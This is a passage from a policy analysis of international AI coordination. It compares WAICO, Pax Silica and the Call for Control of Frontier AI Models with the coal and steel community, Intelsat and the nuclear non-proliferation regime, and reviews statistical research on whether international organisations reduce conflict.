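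Leaving is the harder problem because a state keeps the capabilities it has built. North Korea kept its reactor, plutonium and trained scientists when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that left an AI agreement would keep its chips, its engineers and any model weights it had copied, and it might need only months to develop what the agreement prohibited, where North Korea needed years. MIRI cites the severe sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with states that leave, but those sanctions imposed economic costs without getting North Korea to reverse its decision.

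Sanctions and sabotage would also be far more dangerous against China or the United States than against North Korea, as Baruch's penalties would have been against the Soviet Union. A great power would be better protected against its partner's withdrawal by keeping its data centres and research teams ready to resume work on the day it received notice. But if it cheated, that readiness would leave its partner less time to find out.

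## Voluntary membership: free choice, pressure and rival blocs

Most proposals for a central AI coordination system describe membership as voluntary, but several would cut outsiders off from chips or markets. The right to refuse to join, or to leave later, is worth little to a state that could not manage outside the system. How freely a state joins also affects whether the system can ease a rivalry. If China joined only because the United States had left it no alternative, the Chinese government would have no more reason to trust Washington than before.

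### When joining counts as voluntary

A state joins freely when joining would make it better off and refusing would leave it as it was. For example, an organisation might offer to train a poor country's engineers if the country joins and leave it alone if it doesn't. Even if the country badly needs the training, its choice is free because nobody has made it worse off to get it to sign.

Consent counts for less when other states have deliberately penalized refusal, for example by shutting non-members' software out of their markets. A government in that position still has a choice, and may choose sensibly. But a government threatened with force, or with an embargo its economy could not survive, has no real alternative to joining, so no one can tell from its signature whether it likes the agreement.

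Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Some developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too, but Western governments resisted, and the conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A treaty that China signed to escape a chip embargo would therefore still bind it.

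Whether a government faces an offer or a penalty depends on what it could otherwise expect. A treaty rule that members sell advanced AI chips only to each other would be mostly an offer to Lesotho, which buys hardly any, but a threat of loss to Malaysia, which has large data centres that run on American chips.

Import bans look fairly acceptable by this standard, at least in the certification plan of Trager and colleagues. A country that bars uncertified AI products protects its own citizens, much as it does when it bars unsafe aircraft. Its own companies must meet the same requirements, and a foreign exporter can end the ban by meeting them too. A ban that kept out safe products because their maker's government had declined to join would be much harder to defend.

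Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI would leave states free to stay out but not to build their own frontier AI, because a non-member that exceeded the training limit would lose its AI-related trade with the group. How much pressure this puts on states depends on how much they need AI. If AI did most of the world's work, few governments could refuse the terms, because losing access to it would be like losing electricity.

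Chip denial is more troubling because it limits what the buyer can do rather than what reaches the seller's own citizens. It can prevent a dangerous training run, but it also keeps a rival weak, and the rival cannot tell which is the purpose. One test is what would make sales resume. If a state could buy chips again by accepting the same safety rules as everyone else, it would not have to depend on anyone's goodwill. But Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and no Chinese safety rule could satisfy that aim.

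Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could ultimately destroy the hardware of a state that left and then tried to build superintelligence. This is an outright threat, but the treaty's defenders could reply that the state accepted the risk when it signed, as a home buyer with a mortgage accepts that the bank may take the house. That reply is sound only if the state was free not to sign.

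Denying China chips may also fail to get it to join a shared system. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Bessent said that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own supply. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push their companies towards self-sufficiency and a separate AI ecosystem, according to Asia Times. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, so the pressure could last for some time. But the longer it lasts, the more China will have spent on its own alternatives to what a shared system could offer.

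### What WAICO members have signed

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists eight more that signed soon afterwards: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, published by Xinhua, the state news agency.

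Most members are in Asia and Africa. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 countries. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. However, China is the only member that builds frontier AI.

WAICO mainly offers help with using AI. Its agreement provides for training, joint scientific work, open-source projects and a platform to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, according to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Members would also coordinate their rules and technical standards. Xi has promised seminars for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, according to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future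 of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. The main duty Magliveras describes is paying annual dues, which will follow the Universal Postal Union's scale for member dues and may also reflect a country's level of development. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting data centres or limiting training runs.

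A council of all members decides by consensus if possible. If consensus fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. The table shows how these rules apply to councils of different sizes, assuming that everyone who attends votes.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
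|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 as the smallest winning vote among 29 members, but 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of 20. His larger point still holds, because as few as 18 members, fewer than half, could take a decision in an organisation of 38. Unlike the United States in Intelsat for AGI, China has no veto under these rules and could lose a vote. But members that rely on Chinese training and models may rarely want to outvote China.

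The agreement takes effect, and WAICO can legally begin work, after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, in early November. Magliveras worries that a very small WAICO could take decisions with a single vote in favour. If two of three members attended, that could happen only if one abstained.

Any state may apply to join, with no stated criteria, and the council approves applications. A member may leave by giving at least a year's notice and must still pay what it owes. A year is three times the four months Finke recommends for a limit on training, but the longer notice does little harm because members have so few obligations.

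On paper, joining WAICO is close to freely accepting an offer. Leaving may be harder, for reasons outside the agreement. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions gradually shape what governments accept as good practice by training officials, setting standards and building lasting networks. He expects WAICO to make state control of information seem normal. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO has so far mostly grouped together aid that China already gives country by country. She expects Chinese standards to spread less through documents than through the infrastructure and models that members adopt.

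Blablová's account seems to fit the evidence better, since WAICO has announced few concrete projects. But her point about infrastructure also suggests how a country could join freely and later find it hard to leave. A member that had run its tax office on Chinese models for ten years would struggle to replace them within the one-year notice period for withdrawal.

American policy has made the Chinese offer more attractive. Blablová notes that Washington's changing rules, including its brief controls on Anthropic's models in June, may make China look like the steadier partner.

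### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. Its stated purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies", by which the State Department means reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to pressure other countries. Reliance on China, which dominates rare earth processing, is an obvious example. The department said at the launch that the group was not meant to isolate any one country.

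The Indian Council of World Affairs, cited in Financial Express, says India could gain computing resources, investment, stronger supply chains and more diplomatic influence. This too is mostly an offer, though to countries that already have something to contribute.

On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA lists ten signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against economic coercion, supply chain disruptions and "non-market policies and practices". They also aim to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and to protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive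 groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines.

The United States may also want to make membership exclusive. According to Financial Express, Reuters reported on 14 August that American officials were preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not take part in both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework. The report describes a plan and does not show that any country has received such an ultimatum.

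Kazakhstan would be the hardest case because it belongs to both blocs. On 16 July it signed the WAICO agreement and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, met executives of Chinese technology companies in Shanghai to discuss farming technology, AI and food security, according to Qazinform's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Four months later, Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Washington may have left it out, or Kazakhstan may have stayed away to avoid offending neighbouring China.

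Kazakhstan could still be choosing freely if it had to pick one group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its position before joining either was worth 50. WAICO adds 10 and Pax Silica adds 6, so belonging to both is worth 66. If Washington requires Pax Silica members to leave WAICO, Kazakhstan can have 60 with WAICO or 56 with Pax Silica, and it chooses WAICO. It loses 6, but only because Pax Silica has withdrawn its own benefits, as a club may do.

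Now suppose Washington also stops selling chips that Kazakhstan was buying before Pax Silica existed, which lowers the value of WAICO alone by 12, to 48. Kazakhstan then leaves WAICO and takes the exclusive offer, worth 56. It is still better off than it was at the start, but it has given up the partner it preferred because Washington withdrew trade that had nothing to do with either group. Withdrawing older trade, more than demanding a choice, turns an exclusive offer into pressure.

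Some exclusivity seems reasonable. If Pax Silica members share details of chip designs or security weaknesses, they have good reason to keep those details from a government that works closely with Chinese engineers. But that reason applies only to sensitive work, so it would not justify making Kazakhstan give up WAICO's farming seminars. Washington could protect its secrets by inviting Kazakhstan only to projects that don't involve them.

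Kazakhstan might also put off the choice by delaying ratification, which a government can do for years. It had signed the WAICO agreement but had not ratified it when China became the first to ratify. Once Kazakhstan was a full member, the notice rule would keep it in WAICO for at least a year after it decided to leave.

### The Call for Control

In September 2026 a group of leaders tried an approach that didn't require anyone to take sides. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of Finland's president, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution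 that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

As published on 21 September, the call had 22 signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The call remains open to other leaders.

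The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The signatories therefore cannot test most frontier models without help from governments or companies outside the group. They have some influence, since the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines and the European Commission helps enforce the EU's AI law, but the call does not commit them to using it.

The list still matters because it includes countries from both groups. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration two months later. These governments evidently see no contradiction between taking technology from one great power and asking for rules that would bind both. As far as anyone can tell, they signed without pressure, but they promised only to "explore" an institution, which is little evidence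 of who would accept its inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed directly

The two great powers have preferred to deal with each other directly. Their September summit in Washington produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House fact sheet set a November deadline for the next exchange of views.

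The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) notes that the two governments use different names for the dialogue, even though the fact sheet reported that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". This small difference fits a pattern. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu finds that both governments spoke of stability in their accounts of their May summit but meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. The two governments may also disagree later about what they promised.

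Progress since then has been slow. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents in September, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA. Senior officials contacted each other directly instead. That may be enough while the same people hold office and get on well, though an overnight incident, when officials are harder to reach, would test it.

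Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears to cover much more, but it is vaguer. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets that an AI has chosen is "involved", and neither government has explained which operations count as major. The only detailed account comes from an American official who called the understanding one of the trip's main achievements.

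Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, and the events of that week may explain why he said so. The San Francisco Declaration came out on Sunday. On Monday the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The leaders met on Thursday. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. George Chen, a consultant she interviewed, suggested starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones.

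Each government seems likely to accept steps that require it to give up nothing and to keep competing over everything else. It seems less likely that the pressure and the talks work together. China does have more reason to negotiate when it has something to win back, but it made no public concession on AI in return for easier access to chips that week, and Washington offered none.

Ng reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Sources told the South China Morning Post in July that the United States was treating the summit largely as a setting for that meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). A summit of the world's largest economies would be a natural place for the Call's signatories to press both powers at once, but this will be harder if the two leaders hold their talks apart from the group.

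### Whether rival groups help or harden the division

WAICO and Pax Silica could plausibly become parts of a larger system. WAICO deals mainly with cooperation and rules, while Pax Silica deals with supply chains, so a country can belong to both without making contradictory promises. Each could also get its members used to common standards, which would later leave two sets of standards to reconcile instead of well over a hundred sets of national rules. For example, Pax Silica members could accept a safety test run by a WAICO laboratory if experts from both groups had checked the method.

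If WAICO encouraged stricter testing of AI models, that would be useful even without a final agreement. Blablová points to studies in which the safeguards of leading Chinese models were easier to bypass with prompts than those of comparable Western models. Stricter testing would make people safer in every country that uses the Chinese models.

The opposing case is that each great power wants its group to counter the other's. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's comparison of two diverging paths for the world, one led by China and open to all, the other led by the United States and based on export controls and exclusive clubs. The San Francisco Declaration takes nearly the reverse view, since it objects to coercion and non-market practices, which American officials usually accuse China of. A government that has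 presented its own group as the remedy for the other will struggle to explain why the two should merge.

WAICO's open membership does not guarantee that both sides will join. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite network, attracted only one side even though its *Establishment Agreement* made it an open international organization. The United States could apply to WAICO, but it would have one vote in an organisation based in Shanghai. China would have similar doubts about joining a group that Washington founded to reduce dependence on suppliers like China.

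The AI systems countries use may divide them more firmly than their declarations do. If one group of countries builds its public services on Chinese open-weight models and another on American closed ones, each group will train staff, write regulations and buy chips to suit its models. Common rules would then require one or both groups to replace working systems.

Pax Silica and WAICO are at present only partly blocs, if a bloc is a group that cooperates partly against an outside rival. Pax Silica comes closer, because its members have promised joint action against practices they associate with China, whereas WAICO members have promised little beyond dues and cooperation. The overlap in membership is still an advantage, because Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa can carry proposals between the groups, but only while they can talk to both. An American ultimatum would destroy much of that advantage.

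Even a merger of the two groups would not address the most dangerous part of the rivalry, because neither exists to limit frontier training or inspect the laboratories that do it. The United States and China would still have to agree with each other on limits and inspections. Pressure could get a smaller country to negotiate, but each great power can refuse the other, so any system that binds both will have to offer each something it wants.

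## Easing tension: what earlier international bodies achieved

Rival states have joined shared bodies before, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and Intelsat, which two of the AI proposals copy directly. These bodies' record is the closest thing to evidence on whether joining a central AI coordination system would ease tensions between the United States and China. It is hard to interpret because states often join a body only after they have decided to get along.

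### How to tell whether tension has fallen

Political scientists prefer to measure tension by counting militarised disputes, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. They also track how fast rivals add to their arsenals and how many states are trying to get a particular weapon. Friendly summits are a poor measure. Trump and Xi, for example, had a warm meeting in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its chip controls.

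One of these measures can improve while another worsens. Two rivals may stop threatening each other because both are so heavily armed that a war would destroy them. A treaty may keep a weapon from dozens of states while the states that have it continue their arms race. For AI, the equivalent measures would be cyberattacks and military threats between the two powers, the speed and care with which developers train frontier models, and the number of states with their own frontier projects.

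### Coal and steel in western Europe

France and Germany went to war three times between 1870 and 1939, and each time both made their weapons with coal and steel. In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing both countries' coal and steel production under a common High Authority. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and in April 1951 the six signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community.

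Owners kept their mines and mills, but the High Authority could tax their output, fine companies that broke the rules on prices, and set production quotas in a severe glut if the governments agreed. France could see what German heavy industry was producing, and its steelmakers could buy German coal on the same terms as their German competitors. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, with limits on its steel output. Joining replaced controls that applied only to Germans with rules that applied to all six members, so membership increased West Germany's independence.

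France and Germany have not fought since. They also settled a dispute over the Saar, a coal region that France had separated from Germany after the war. After its voters rejected a plan for European status in 1955, France let it join West Germany in 1957. Arms building did not slow. West Germany began to rearm in 1955, but it did so inside NATO, and its neighbours accepted it.

It is unclear how much of this the Community achieved. The United States had promised in 1949 to defend western Europe and kept an army in West Germany, so France could let German industry recover without having to face Germany alone. The Soviet Union gave France and West Germany a common enemy, which looked more dangerous after the Korean War began in June 1950. Norway and Denmark, which Germany had occupied, and Britain, which it had bombed, stayed out of the Community in the 1950s and 1960s. Their relations with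 West Germany were just as peaceful, and they too belonged to NATO.

Sharing an alliance with the United States doesn't guarantee peace, however. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and have come close to war several times since. Most plausibly, American protection made it safe for France to try reconciling with Germany, and the Community then gave French and German officials a place to settle their disputes and a reason to keep doing so.

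The members also kept control of what mattered most to them. When the High Authority asked for emergency powers over coal production in 1959, the governments refused. The same six states had founded Euratom in 1957 to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy. But France kept its bomb programme outside Euratom and tested a weapon in 1960. Members of a shared AI laboratory could likewise pool their ordinary models and develop the decisive ones at home.

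The United States and China have no common enemy and no protector that could reassure them both. A shared fear of losing control of AI might serve the same purpose as a common enemy. But French and German leaders could gauge the Soviet threat by counting army divisions, while American and Chinese leaders disagree about how real the danger from AI is.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, grew out of Cold War rivalry. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked advisers how the United States could win the space race. MacAskill and Hadshar recount that the resulting report recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. American officials wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, to keep them from turning communist and to spread American culture.

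The project did help settle a quarrel among allies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. They accepted an American majority in return for satellite service, free access to the inventions and technical data, and a return on their investment. Their companies could also win contracts if they matched competitors on price and quality. The first satellite launched in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The partners gained a larger say when the members renegotiated the agreement.

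The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, since the founders had committed to a single system open to all states. But votes depended on use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic, and all later members together could hold at most 17 per cent. The American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Even if the Soviet Union had held all 17 per cent, the United States could have passed the most important decisions without Soviet support, because it needed only 12.5 of the other founders' roughly 32 per cent. China would be in much the same position in Intelsat for AGI.

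In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight of its allies founded Intersputnik, in which every member had one vote. It remained tiny beside Intelsat, according to MacAskill and Hadshar, so the United States lost little by the terms it had set for Intelsat, but those terms did not bring the rivals together either. Relations between the superpowers improved in the early 1970s while each ran its own satellites, and the improvement owed more to their missile negotiations than to Intelsat.

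The two systems were used together in one case, the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to move it onto satellites, with one circuit through Intelsat and another through the Soviet Molniya satellites, so neither had to rely on the other's equipment. The channel for AI incidents could work the same way, with each government using its own AI to detect trouble and a common procedure for telling the other.

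MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat proof that several states can build a commercially and strategically important technology together and achieve what they intended. That conclusion is fair, but the United States intended to win the Cold War contest for influence. MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge that AGI has more important military uses than communications satellites had. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, which made the civilian one easier to share.

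### The bargain over the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament and to help the rest with peaceful nuclear technology, while the rest promise never to seek nuclear weapons. Many of the states without nuclear weapons called this unfair at the time, and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* quotes an Argentine description of the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

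The United States wanted a nuclear nonproliferation treaty because it expected many more states to seek the bomb, particularly after China's first test in 1964 (Gibbons, 2021, *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, the two rivals put forward identical drafts. They could cooperate because both wanted to deny the weapon to others and the treaty did not restrict their competition with each other.

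Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In 1963 Kennedy warned that the number could increase vastly within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* puts the number of countries able to build nuclear weapons at about 40 and the number that have done so at nine. In the first fifty years of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, North Korea was the only member to leave, and no state succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Some tried, including Iraq, which ran a large secret programme while a member. Inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

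The treaty did much less to limit the building of weapons. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from under 40,000 in 1970 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Deep cuts came only after relations between the two countries improved. An AI treaty like this would have the United States and China keep dangerous models from everybody else while they continued to race each other. Both governments might sign it readily, and it could make terrorism less likely, but it would not reduce their fear of each other.

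China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, the same year as France. By then it had a substantial arsenal, and the treaty recognised it as a nuclear power. That history suggests Beijing might respond to a two-class system for AI by waiting until it could join the upper class.

Some states needed more than the offer of civilian technology to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from states that had not ratified it. Until then, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, because Japan's indecision kept China uncertain about Japanese intentions. The United States had been weakening a treaty it sponsored in order to gain an advantage over a rival, and a great power could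 do the same to an AI agreement.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so its record as a member without a bomb doesn't show that the treaty disarmed it. This is an example of the selection problem. States that already intend to behave well are the most likely to join, so members can look better than outsiders even when membership changes nothing.

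Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, 20 are seeking them, and a treaty changes no state's intentions. If 75 of the uninterested states and 5 of the seekers join, then 5 of the 80 members (6 per cent) are seeking nuclear weapons, compared with 15 of the 20 non-members (75 per cent). A researcher comparing the two groups would find a large difference, even though the treaty had no effect.

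Gibbons notes that only five states are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four of them (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) have nuclear weapons.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes three kinds of state that might join the treaty. Some never wanted the bomb and welcome the civilian technology. Others want the bomb but join because allies press them and they fear becoming outcasts, and inspections then make a weapons programme difficult. In the third kind, one government joins and a later, more ambitious one regrets it, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third kinds. Nobody can tell from the data which kind a state is, because all three have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb.

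Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to address the problem in a 2016 article. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and then compared similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent for members.

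That effect is large, but earlier work makes it less surprising. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate strong evidence if hidden differences between members and non-members are small, and reports that such differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But the most important difference is whether a government secretly wants a bomb, and governments try hardest to hide that. Few states have ever run weapons programmes, so new archival evidence about when one began could also change the results.

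The treaty probably restrained some states, though perhaps by less than the sixfold difference implies. Other influences also discouraged states from building nuclear weapons, including the American promise to use its own to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany. *The IAEA Solution* says civilian help did much to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to do without the bomb. Ukraine is a weak example, because it gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia and others, and Russia later invaded it.

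### When civilian help spreads the weapon

The treaty's incentive for joining may also have worked against its purpose. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the treaty, but a member could produce plutonium in the same way.

In 2009, Fuhrmann tested the wider pattern using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving help from the International Atomic Energy Agency with the nuclear fuel cycle (making and reprocessing reactor fuel) were also more likely to pursue weapons, although one might expect the agency's help to be safer.

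Selection also complicates these results. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with reprocessing, so the ambition may come before the assistance. The assistance would still make that ambition easier to fulfil. States should therefore choose carefully what assistance they offer, since a reprocessing plant brings the recipient much nearer to a bomb, while medical isotopes bring it no nearer.

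An AI coordination system that rewarded restraint with technology would need to make a similar distinction. Training for doctors and a weather-warning system seem safe to give to anyone. A model that writes and tests software is more like the reprocessing plant, because its owner can use it to find weaknesses in other countries' networks or to build better AI.

### Shared membership and armed disputes

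The treaty's record concerns one weapon, but researchers have also asked whether states that belong to the same international organisations have fewer military disputes of any kind. The first large study, by David Singer and Michael Wallace in 1970, found that states founded many new organisations when wars ended, but there was very little evidence that these organisations then prevented wars.

Later results conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of states with more shared memberships in international organizations had fewer disputes. Erik Gartzke and two colleagues found that such pairs had more disputes, after accounting for the time since each pair's last dispute.

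Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2006), in *Power Positions*, show how fragile such findings are. They studied about 149,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1885 to 1992. In their main model, each additional shared membership raises the odds of a dispute by about 1.5 per cent, so 20 more memberships would raise the odds by about 35 per cent. When they counted only the first year of each dispute, 20 more memberships would instead lower the odds by about 20 per cent. Both results are statistically significant. A policy should not rest on an estimate whose direction depends on how researchers count disputes, and Hafner-Burton and Montgomery themselves doubt that the figure means much.

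They think a state's position in the whole network of organisations matters more. They grouped states into clusters with similar patterns of shared membership, whether or not those states had many ties to each other. They also gave each state a prestige score, the sum of its shared memberships with every other state. The table shows how the estimated chance of a dispute changes with these positions, with everything else at its average.

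| Pair of states | Chance of a dispute in a year | Difference from the average pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair | 0.24% | – |
| Same cluster | 0.21% | 13% lower |
| Different clusters | 0.25% | 4% higher |
| Equal prestige | 0.29% | 21% higher |
| Most unequal prestige | 0.06% | 75% lower |
| Both in very small clusters | 0.17% | 29% lower |
| At least one in the largest cluster | 0.30% | 25% higher |
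| Different clusters, equal prestige, one cluster very large | 0.40% | 66% higher |
| Same small cluster, most unequal prestige | 0.04% | 83% lower |

Disputes were rarest between states of very unequal standing, perhaps because the weaker state gives way before either threatens force. This is not encouraging for the United States and China, which both belong to many organisations. If each also gathered a large group of followers, they would come close to the most dangerous combination in the table. But the averages come mostly from pairs of much weaker states, and the data end in 1992, so they are weak evidence about two nuclear powers today. The effect of prestige was consistent across all the models, but the effects of the clusters were less so.

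Other researchers ask what kind of organisation two states share, which seems more useful to anyone designing one. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004) sorted 297 organisations by how much they could do, classing 198 as minimal, 52 as structured and only 47 as interventionist. Their results suggest that an organisation is likely to affect military disputes only if it has a security mandate and well-developed institutions. On this evidence, a body that only held seminars on AI would barely change the risk of conflict.

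Boehmer and colleagues also dealt with a selection problem that runs in the opposite direction from the treaty's. A country that is active around the world joins more organisations and has more interests to quarrel over, so membership can look more dangerous than it is. They therefore allowed for each country's involvement in world affairs, which they measured by the number of diplomatic missions.

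Members' political systems may matter too. Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, found that organisations made up mostly of democracies were much better than others at keeping peace among their members. They suggest that such organisations make promises more believable, settle disputes and accustom governments to peaceful behaviour. Members that were not democracies benefited too. This gives some support to bringing China into a mostly democratic body, provided it would accept being in the minority. A body with only two members, or one like WAICO with China at its centre, would not have the same composition.

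The most useful finding for AI is that disputes were shorter when the two states belonged to more of the same organisations. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010) reported this in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, which studied disputes between 1950 and 2000 and allowed for which states got into disputes at all. Organisations designed to help states keep their promises shortened disputes, while those that could only supply information made no difference to their length.

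This result fits Robert Powell's account of war as a commitment problem. It also suggests that once Washington and Beijing were in a serious confrontation over AI, the better information an incident channel provides might do little by itself to end it. They would also need some way to ensure that both sides kept to a settlement. The channel might still prevent disputes from starting by mistake, but this result does not test that.

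### Whether AI is enough like the bomb

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the nuclear record is the wrong guide for AI governance. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the nuclear regime as essentially a cartel of exporters. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such ingredient.

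A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Algorithms and finished models are even easier to copy.

Later events only partly support them. China's chip shortage has lasted, yet its best models are only about seven months behind. Chip controls evidently slow a rival without stopping it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can give the leader more time, and ask how the leader should use it. One possible answer is to negotiate while the chips are still scarce.

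They also point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI can be used in almost every industry, and most of its military uses will not be weapons. This is their strongest point against copying the treaty's bargain. The uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is a few per cent uranium-235 and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure how far a state is from a weapon. AI has no comparable measurement, so it would be hard to give a state the civilian benefits while keeping it from the dangerous abilities.

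Their remaining objection is that AI becomes more useful gradually, as its performance improves, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could keep states from crossing. Nuclear weapons have such a threshold, because acquiring even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position.

Stafford and Trager had defended the comparison on this point three years earlier, in *The IAEA Solution*. They distinguish the race to build the first bomb, in which a country that has almost succeeded has almost nothing, from the later race to add more, in which the hundredth warhead adds less than the first. AI development resembles both, because ordinary advances bring immediate benefits but a system able to improve itself might bring a sudden leap. Overall, they think it is more like the race for the first bomb.

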